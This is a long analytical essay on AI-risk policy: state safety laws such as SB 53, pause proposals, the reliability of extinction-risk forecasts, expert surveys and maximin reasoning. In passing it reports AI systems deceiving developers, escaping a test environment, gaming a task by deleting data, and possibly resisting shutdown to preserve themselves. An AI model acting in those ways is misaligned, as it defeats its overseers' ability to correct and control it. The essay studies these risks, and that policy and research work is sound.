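Some campaigners want AI development to stop. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to "pause giant AI experiments" (as quoted by Brookings) for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought this was far too little. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* quotes his demand that governments shut down all the large computer clusters used to train AI, track every AI chip sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. None of the laws described above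 includes a pause.

### Which measures fit the charge

The laws in California and New York fit the critics' argument poorly. They don't ban any model or require a license to build one. Moses, who wants stricter rules, complains that California law sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. According to Brookings, much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claim to do, so the additional cost of complying should be modest.

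The case for these laws also doesn't depend on a high probability of extinction. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Someone who thinks AI can't cause human extinction could still support a law against a billion-dollar cyberattack. The law is also narrow, since three of its four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

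Support for such rules extends beyond people who are frightened of AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. It makes sense to start by finding out more, because acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected.

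Kuran and Sunstein's proposed database of risks had a similar purpose, but these laws inform officials more than they inform the public. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes the New York exemption. California will publish only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027.

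The theory that regulation protects large companies from competition doesn't fit these laws well either. Their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they burden established companies more than start-ups. A critic could reply that modest laws create an agency and a legal framework that later governments can use to impose harsher rules. That may happen, but the same objection applies to almost any first law on a subject, and the critic would still need to show that the later rules were bad.

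Compulsory audits and kill switches are harder to classify. An outside evaluation costs money and may delay a release, but it tests whether a company's safety claims are true. The drawbacks of a kill switch depend on who controls it. Requiring a company to be able to turn off its own model may be a small burden, and most companies would presumably want that ability anyway. Letting an official order a shutdown is riskier, because a frightened official could use the power when a model is harmless and millions of people depend on it. The European power to have a model withdrawn raises the same concern, although the Act requires companies to assess many risks besides extinction.

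The charge that fear is distorting regulation best fits calls for a pause. Their supporters explicitly appeal to extinction or the loss of human control, and a long pause would impose large and immediate costs to prevent a disaster whose probability nobody can measure. Like Japan's nuclear shutdown, it would deprive people of a technology's benefits while its risks remained uncertain. Thierer (2023) opposed the six-month pause and recommended a discussion in which the AI scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun argued for regulating particular uses of AI without stopping the underlying research. Enforcing a worldwide halt would require the kind of control over computing that Thierer fears.

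Showing that supporters of a pause are afraid doesn't settle whether the danger is great enough to justify one. A six-month pause would also sacrifice far less than the indefinite shutdown Yudkowsky wants, so a much lower probability of catastrophe would be enough to justify it.

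## The case that AI risk estimates are too unreliable to justify restrictions

Ball complained that one researcher's estimate of the danger had no visible support. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that no existing estimate of extinction-level AI risk has a good enough basis to justify restricting AI development, though they don't claim that the danger is small.

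Critics of these estimates argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, even though a company may act on a hunch. Suppose a government wants to stop companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download. The people who would lose out can ask why they should accept the restriction, and if the government answers with a probability, it has to explain how it got that number. Nobody would accept a forecast of an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years just because it included a percentage.

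### Three ways to support a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a skeptic. The most common is induction, which means looking at how often something happened in similar cases. A car insurer, for example, uses past accidents among similar drivers, who form the reference class. The forecaster always has to choose which cases are similar enough. For car accidents, that choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so, but it matters more in politics. No country had ever left the euro when Greece came close to doing so in 2015, so a forecaster could compare the crisis with other difficult negotiations or with other cases where a country might withdraw from an international agreement.

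People have tried to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI by comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn anything from these comparisons about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, even though this has never happened, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can then use nuclear test data and some physics to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no equivalent theory. Some researchers estimate the computing power that human-level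 AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much less reliable than the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't address whether people would stay in control.

That leaves personal judgment, or "feelings dressed up as numbers." Some well-known forecasters would agree. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Hinton puts the danger at 10% to 20% but says anyone who gives such an estimate is "just making a wild guess." The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

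### Why a good track record may not help

People often trust a forecaster who can't fully explain a prediction but has usually been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record justifies this trust when the prediction is about AI extinction. Predicting elections well doesn't show that someone can predict alien landings, and AI extinction is also very different from anything forecasters have practiced on. Nor could anyone score a forecast after extinction, because nobody would be alive.

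They also argue that ordinary scoring can't catch a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers. Suppose F and G each predict a long list of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is the better forecaster, since G overstates the probability of that event by a factor of 10,000.

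The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event whose true probability p is below 1%, G's expected error exceeds F's by (0.01 − p)². Only one event in a hundred is that unlikely, so the average gap across all events is 0.01³/3, or about 0.0000003. Luck changes the score on a single event by about 0.3, roughly a million times as much. The effect of luck on an average shrinks with the square root of the number of events, so it would take about a million squared, or a trillion, events before F could be expected to score reliably better than G. It would take around a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

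These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, and one of them may get a luckier set. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck affects them equally and cancels out. The same calculation then gives roughly a hundred thousand events for either score, or around a thousand if every event has a true probability below 1%. Researchers could conceivably collect a thousand rare events, such as dam failures and plane crashes, so the bias is detectable in principle. But a forecaster who did well on dam failures might still have no skill at estimating AI risk.

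The logarithmic score may also push estimates upward. It imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens, and no comparable penalty for giving 1% to something with a one-in-a-million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster who is unsure of the probability does best to report the mean of the possible values, which can be far above the median. If a forecaster is 90% confident that the risk is one in a million but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 5%, the median is one in a million and the mean is about 0.5%, or 5,000 times as high.

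Narayanan and Kapoor say this may inflate risk estimates. But a regulator calculating expected value should use the mean rather than the median, because the mean gives the 5% possibility its due weight.

### Who makes the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor give a more persuasive reason to suspect that the estimates are inflated. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and people who believe that can easily think the change might be for the worse. Among people who work on AI safety, giving a high estimate has also become a way to show commitment. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction.

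Estimates of AI risk can vary greatly depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave an average estimate of 50.5% for existential risk from AI before the event began, while AI researchers answering a very similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%. People who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, but the wording also differed slightly and AI had advanced a great deal between the two surveys.

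Officials can misunderstand risk estimates. Lina Khan described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think an optimist's figure would be about a thousand times lower. They think experts are turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers turn back into vague fears. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer a plain statement of concern like the one from the Center for AI Safety, though they strongly disagree with its content.

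### Their advice to governments

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across the range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also want officials to respond faster to new evidence. But they would reject policies that seem attractive only if the danger is urgent and serious, above all restrictions on AI development. A government that believed there was a 1% chance of billions of deaths might consider stopping AI development altogether, so Narayanan and Kapoor think it matters a great deal that no sound method supports that estimate.

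Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, such as a model's performance on real work or its effect on jobs. The outcomes are known soon enough for people to learn who predicts them well. But the milestones need careful definitions. When the essay appeared, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

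In the technocratic critique, Breyer wanted experts to correct the public's mistakes about probability. But Narayanan and Kapoor deny that experts have any special knowledge of how likely AI catastrophe is, so a group like Breyer's would have no basis for correcting the public. Their argument also doesn't help critics such as Andreessen, who needs the probability to be close to zero. And if nobody knows the odds, it is hard to accuse a frightened public of giving them too little weight.

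### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were either experts on particular dangers or superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions, mostly about politics and economics. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money for persuading others.

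The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the participants' written reasons were much like anyone else's speculation about superintelligent machines.

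Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues think people behave this way when they look for evidence that confirms their views and nobody will soon prove them wrong.

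The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with two groups of 11 people, one concerned about AI risk and one skeptical. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. This time the definition included some disasters short of extinction. The gap of more than 150-fold shows how far apart well-informed people can be, but it doesn't show how much experts in general disagree, because the organizers chose participants who disagreed strongly.

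By 2025, outcomes were available for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. On average, the experts had given a 24.6% chance to the results AI systems achieved on four tests, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

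The two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. Individual forecasters did no better than they would have by assuming either that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy considerably, which is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about combining estimates. But a median can't remove a mistake that most people share, and both groups made the same mistake about AI.

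People's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main point, because nobody can use these results to decide whether 3% or 0.38% is closer to the truth. The results also undermine one of their smaller points, that anyone who uses such estimates should trust the forecasting specialists over the AI experts, because the specialists were less accurate about AI.

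The results also suggest that the 2022 estimates of extinction risk were too low, at least by the participants' own reasoning. After the tournament, the organizers asked some of them to assume that AI able to replace human workers would arrive by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with the 0.225% that the same people had given for extinction from AI without it. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Someone who now expects such AI sooner should therefore expect more danger. But all four tests reflected the same surprise, the rapid improvement of large language models, and a model that solves hard mathematics problems won't necessarily escape human control.

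### Surveys of AI researchers and the wording of questions

In a 2023 survey, which was much larger than the tournament, 1,321 AI researchers estimated how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median estimate was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. A campaigner can therefore cite the mean and an opponent the median without either misreporting the survey.

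Wording can matter even more than the choice of average. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for advanced AI shifted by more than 69 years depending on whether the question described human-level machine intelligence or the full automation of labor. In an experiment alongside the 2022 tournament, members of the public who answered in percentages put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 5%. Others, who saw examples of very unlikely events and then answered in odds, gave a median below one in ten million. The organizers didn't run this experiment on the experts, who might have been less easily swayed.

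Agreement isn't necessarily a sign of accuracy. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the 2023 question. The human answers had ranged from 0% to 100%, but the middle 90% of the models' estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. More reasoning hardly changed the models' estimates. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so the similar answers may amount to a single opinion.

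### The newest expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the survey's founding report, it is meant to systematically map the full range of views about AI, which little earlier work had done.

One round of the survey dealt with large-scale disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population died within five years. They answered once on the assumption that AI progress would be slow up to 2030, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and once on the assumption that it would be rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median answers from May and June 2026 were:

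| Assumed AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A disaster on this scale could leave most of humanity alive, so these figures should be higher than estimates of extinction risk. The figures also complicate Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that hardly any evidence could change people's minds about the risk. If the experts mean what they say, evidence that AI is progressing rapidly should raise their estimates for this century about fivefold.

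Forecasters can learn from results that arrive quickly, but a forecast about 2100 gives them no such results to learn from. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and the superforecasters had changed their minds more. The same survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answers were between three and four hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed in May.

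Experts and superforecasters disagreed less about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public gave only 35%, the reverse of what Breyer would have expected. Such an event is also far closer to past experience, since forecasters mostly had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections are much weaker here, and laws like SB 53 are partly about disasters of this size.

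Some newer figures look more alarming than they are. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to inequality. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organizations and governments took no new steps against AI risks. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

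But "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy. These outcomes differ greatly, and none is close to extinction. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarize beliefs, are not calibrated frequencies, and should not be combined. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. But the experts never estimated that figure, and one disaster could easily count under several of the risks.

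The Delphi figures are also hard to reconcile with those of the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's median expert gave at most a one-in-four chance that any AI-driven event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2031. The Delphi experts gave nearly the same chance to catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone. The broader definition of harm and the use of averages instead of medians may explain some of the difference. Even so, a legislator would get a very different impression of the risk depending on which panel they relied on.

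### Why experts disagree

Expert disagreement would matter less if one side knew more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the danger. The rest saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

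People in the first cluster knew less about AI safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving system, compared with 41% of the others.

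Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. That is possible, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. Familiarity with instrumental convergence also had only a weak correlation (−0.23) with the belief that others overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so skeptics could likewise attribute their worry to unfamiliarity.

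Field gave respondents one of four short texts to read, ranging from a vivid account of future AI to a news article that didn't mention extinction, and found no clear effect on their opinions about AI risk. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and those interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer. Of those who responded, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstate such risks. Many experts evidently take the danger seriously without finding the most alarming claims convincing.

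### Estimating the steps separately

Tokson thinks Narayanan and Kapoor give up on estimation too soon. Human extinction caused by AI has no precedent, but he argues that its component events do, so a forecaster can estimate the probability of each and multiply them. AI already surpasses people at chess, Go and many other tasks, which gives some indication of whether it will surpass them at everything. Developers have already built systems that didn't do what they wanted, such as one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it. The arrival of a more capable species has a precedent in humans, who have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level.

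Breaking a question into parts is useful because it shows where people disagree. But errors in the parts also multiply. The following figures are only an illustration, and each later step assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Half the middle estimate | Middle estimate | Twice the middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AI more capable than people | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Its goals conflict with human interests | 10% | 20% | 40% |
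| It causes human extinction | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| All three | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.4% |

If the estimates for all three steps are too high or too low by a factor of two, the result is off by a factor of eight in that direction, so the highest answer is 64 times the lowest. If the errors were unrelated, some would cancel out, and the result would typically be off by a factor of about three. Field's results suggest that the errors will often be related. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will tend to choose low numbers for several steps, while someone who thinks of it as an agent will tend to choose high ones. The calculation can also underestimate the total risk because it covers only one route to extinction. It leaves out, for instance, the possibility that a terrorist uses an obedient AI to design a weapon.

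The precedents also vary in quality. There is plenty of evidence about AI's growing abilities, and a fair amount about systems that pursue the wrong goals. The comparison with endangered animals is much weaker, since no animal designed the species that displaced it or could study it beforehand. Tokson concedes that the precedents are imperfect and that AI's risks are more uncertain than those of climate change or pandemics, while Narayanan and Kapoor concede that having a reference class is a matter of degree. They mainly disagree about how good an estimate has to be before a government may use it. An estimate of somewhere between 0.1% and 6.4% would satisfy Tokson but not Narayanan and Kapoor.

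Tokson also relies too heavily on expert opinion. He writes that a majority of AI experts put the risk of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. In the 2023 survey, the median answer to the question described above was 5%, so fewer than half of those respondents gave a higher figure. The survey also asked about extinction in other ways, and one of those wordings may support him, but a claim about what most experts believe shouldn't depend on which wording someone picks.

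### Whether unreliability cuts both ways

Narayanan and Kapoor write in their essay that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. A reader who commented on the essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident of that claim either. The reader accepted that policies should do some good if the risk is negligible but thought they should also do good if the risk is high.

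The first objection is only partly right. People can sometimes tell that a measure will make a danger worse without knowing how large it is, just as they know that removing a car's brakes is a bad idea without knowing the odds of a crash. But Narayanan and Kapoor would need evidence that restrictions make the danger worse, and in this essay they only promise to provide it later. Calling restrictions unnecessary is harder to defend, because that depends on how large the danger is.

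The second objection is more serious. Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents may be worthwhile even if the chance of extinction is one in a million, but they may not be enough if it is one in ten. Narayanan and Kapoor rule out restrictions that are worthwhile only when the risk is high. They are therefore basing policy on the low end of the range, even though they say nobody knows where in the range the truth lies. Tokson bases policy on the high end because he thinks uncertainty about a possible catastrophe favors precaution.

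Narayanan and Kapoor justify scrutinizing overestimates of AI risk more than underestimates in a footnote about the burden of proof. They accept that forecasters might underestimate the risk, though they find the reasons for thinking so less persuasive. But they argue that people who want to restrict freedom rely on high estimates, and so must justify those estimates and answer the suspicion that they are inflated. If someone proposed restrictions because the risk was low, Narayanan and Kapoor would want the same scrutiny for underestimates.

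That is a reasonable principle for a free society, but it is about who has to persuade whom and is not evidence that the risk is low. It can also be too strict. Tokson objects that a huge number of existing laws would be invalid if governments could never limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. Governments also often put the burden of proof on those who create a risk. A drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it, because an unsafe drug would harm other people. Someone who builds a potentially dangerous AI system also exposes others to a risk they haven't accepted.

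It would be more sensible to require stronger evidence for more burdensome restrictions. A rough estimate may be enough to justify making companies report serious incidents, while a worldwide halt would need a much better argument. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, saying that forecasts need less justification when the policy has lower stakes. But Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call the probabilities highly uncertain and still conclude that even a small risk of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on AI safety research.

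Another reader pointed out that officials need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which they can't learn from an overall estimate. A forecaster can first estimate the danger from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such starting point, because people create the danger and companies already try to make their products controllable for commercial reasons. Two forecasters who both estimate the risk at 2% may be assuming very different amounts of regulation.

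Citing a low risk estimate as an argument against regulation can be circular, because the estimate may already assume regulation. Some participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey doubted that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protective rules first. If governments treated those low estimates as proof that rules were unnecessary, they would remove one of the reasons the estimates were low.

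## The case for precaution when probabilities are unknown

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development because there are no reliable probabilities. Other writers draw the opposite conclusion from the same lack. They can draw on Sunstein's exception for cases where nobody can assign probabilities, an idea he developed in a 2024 paper that mentions AI.

### Sunstein's exception

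Sunstein thinks worst-case analysis is reasonable when officials face uncertainty instead of risk, meaning that they can't assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, because they then have good reason to follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. He makes this exception while discussing a dispute over environmental law. Before 1986, federal regulations required agencies to analyze the worst case when they assessed a project's environmental effects, and to indicate how probable it was. In one case, a development plan in Washington State could, at worst, have devastated a herd of mule deer. The Reagan administration dropped the requirement and told agencies to investigate unlikely harms only if real evidence supported them. Sunstein considers this change a rational protection against probability neglect.

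Officials may not know whether a danger is improbable or its probability is unknown. Sunstein's examples of excessive fear include the anthrax attacks of October 2001, in which, by his count, four people died and about a dozen others fell ill. The chance of infection was tiny, yet governments and companies took extraordinary care with the mail. But he concedes that they faced an unknown probability of a major health problem, so responding was appropriate, and that this was perhaps a case of uncertainty. The same precautions could therefore show probability neglect or good sense, depending on what anyone could have known at the time.

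Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to make people worse off. He allows four exceptions. In two of them, eliminating the worst case may pass an ordinary cost-benefit test anyway, either because the disaster is fairly likely or because it is so bad that even a small chance of it matters. In the third, very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. The fourth is Knightian uncertainty. Sunstein's *Averting Catastrophe* applies the same thinking to disasters in general, arguing that the rule may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is too terrible to contemplate.

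### The maximin rule and Rawls's conditions

The 2024 paper borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With option A, you either receive $100 or are shot. With option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. The maximin rule favors B because its worst outcome, a slap on the wrist, is better than being shot, the worst outcome of A. If you knew the chance of being shot was 1 in 10 million, A might be the better choice, but without any information about the odds, choosing A seems reckless.

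The best-known defense of the rule comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it in his theory of justice. He imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. Rawls called maximin an unusual rule and thought it plausible only in special circumstances, which have three main features:

1. The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
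2. The chooser cares very little for anything above the minimum that the rule guarantees.
3. The rejected options have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

The case for maximin is strongest when all three conditions fully hold. Sunstein compares this situation to a bet in which you can lose a great deal but can't win anything you value.

In 2006 Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into a precautionary principle under which governments should act to avoid the worst case when those conditions hold. He added the condition that the threat must be realistic, because otherwise anyone could block a policy by inventing a disaster it might cause. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Gardiner thinks his principle fits everyday decisions such as buying insurance. He also thinks it fits climate change, since the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities,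 the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy can manage the cost of cutting emissions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a varied set of practices from navigation captures what people mean by precaution better than Gardiner's principle does.

The test of realism is hard to apply because, as Sunstein points out, anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already given it a very low probability, even though the probabilities are supposed to be unknown. Shue (2015) suggests a test that doesn't use probabilities. The mechanism by which the disaster would happen must be well understood, and observations must show that the conditions for it are coming together. He intends this test for threats of massive loss of life that people can prevent without excessive cost.

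Climate change passes Shue's test easily, because scientists understand how greenhouse gases trap heat and can measure the gases building up. AI is a harder case. The proposed mechanism is that a system more capable than people would pursue a goal that conflicts with theirs and stop them from switching it off. Some of the conditions seem to be forming, since AI is becoming more capable very quickly and at least one model has got out of a test environment. But researchers don't understand well whether such a system would have stable goals of its own, or how it would overcome everyone who opposed it. AI passes the philosopher David Resnik's looser test, which the encyclopedia also describes, much more easily. Resnik considers a threat plausible if there are good scientific arguments for it, such as analogies with known cases.

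### Four objections to the rule

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under uncertainty. The first, which he finds weakest, is that the rule is trivial, since people should obviously pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe and don't need a theory to tell them so. Sunstein replies that real precautions rarely require so small a sacrifice. Eliminating the worst case for every possible pandemic might require people to stay at home indefinitely, and eliminating the worst cases for AI would mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more." These sacrifices show that the rule is not trivial, but they also undermine it, because Rawls's second condition fails whenever people care about what they give up. Anyone who wants to use maximin for precautions that require large sacrifices has to abandon that condition and find another justification.

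A second objection, which economists made against Rawls, is that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Suppose option A offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. Option B offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Under maximin you should choose B, which is absurd. Sunstein answers that the example works only because it gives the probabilities. Someone who knows nothing about the odds can choose the safer option without being infinitely averse to risk. But he grants that the objection has force under bounded uncertainty. If officials know that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, they shouldn't act as if it might be 90%.

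Another objection is the economists' view that uncertainty doesn't exist. Milton Friedman defended it on the grounds that we can infer people's probabilities from their choices. Sunstein replies that we could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars, strangers and mysterious noises, but that wouldn't mean the dogs know the odds. He also imagines an urn with 250 balls, blue and green in unknown proportions. You win $1,000 if you draw a blue ball and lose $1,000 if you draw a green one. You may decide to play, but nobody can work out from your decision how many balls are blue.

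A government without a reliable probability still has to decide whether to ban a technology, and either choice implies a judgment about whether the danger is great enough to justify a ban. Refusing to state a probability doesn't remove that judgment, and it makes the judgment harder to examine.

Sunstein takes most seriously the objection that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually find relevant frequencies or at least agree on a range, such as a 1% to 5% chance of catastrophe. He accepts this but insists that exceptions do arise and that we are living with some of them. He argues that AI is one mostly by asking whether the probability of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and on what basis anyone could choose.

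*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the situation with frontier AI is worse than Knight's because it involves "radical uncertainty," in which people can't conceive of all the relevant events, let alone assign probabilities to them. That would be a problem for maximin too, because the rule requires a list of outcomes. It is less of a problem for extinction, because people can name that outcome and rank it near the bottom of any list even if they can't imagine how AI would cause it.

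### What following the rule gives up

Sunstein replaces Rawls's second condition with two questions. How much worse is the worst case than the other bad outcomes? And what do people lose by following maximin? He illustrates them with a choice between two options whose probabilities nobody knows:

| | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 10 | −5 |
| Second option | 15 | −6 |

Maximin favors the first option because its worst outcome is −5 rather than −6. Whether that is sensible depends on what the numbers stand for. Maximin is much more attractive if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but there is no good reason to insist on the first option if that difference hardly matters and 15 is much better than 10. Similarly, suppose a new technology would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. Under maximin, a government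 should ban it, even though most countries can afford to lose $10 million.

Comparing the payoffs of two options relies on a hidden assumption about the odds, although Sunstein describes it as a crude form of cost-benefit analysis that works without probabilities. Suppose the two options turn out well or badly together, and the chance that they turn out badly is p. Compared with the first option, the second gains 5 points in the good case and loses 1 in the bad case, so it has the higher expected value when 5(1 − p) is greater than p, or when p is below 5/6. Someone who picks the second option is assuming that the bad case isn't overwhelmingly likely. That assumption is easy to accept here, and comparing payoffs is useful because it shows how much one would have to assume.

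We can apply the same method to AI using invented numbers. Let 0 stand for the world continuing roughly as it is. Suppose developing advanced AI would be worth 100 if it went well, by curing diseases and ending much poverty, and −1,000 if it caused human extinction. Halting development would be worth 0 either way. Under maximin, governments should halt, giving up a large possible gain to avoid a possible loss ten times as large.

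Suppose instead that the worst AI could do is a serious but recoverable disaster, worth −10. Governments following maximin would still halt AI, even though they would give up a gain of 100 to avoid a loss of 10. The rule gives the same answer in both cases because it ignores the gains. A defender of halting AI therefore needs to show that extinction is a realistic outcome, not just that AI could do some harm.

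### Large benefits and dangerous precautions

These examples show why AI fits Rawls's conditions badly. His second condition requires people to care little about the gains they give up, but most people care about cures for diseases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Many people would put extinction in that category, so on this reading AI could meet the condition however large its benefits.

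But people also have to find the guaranteed minimum acceptable. A healthy person in a rich country may be content to live without advanced AI. Someone with an incurable disease, or a parent who can't afford enough food, may not regard the present as an acceptable minimum. Sunstein similarly worries that strict regulation of genetically modified crops might deprive very poor people of a cheap source of nutrition.

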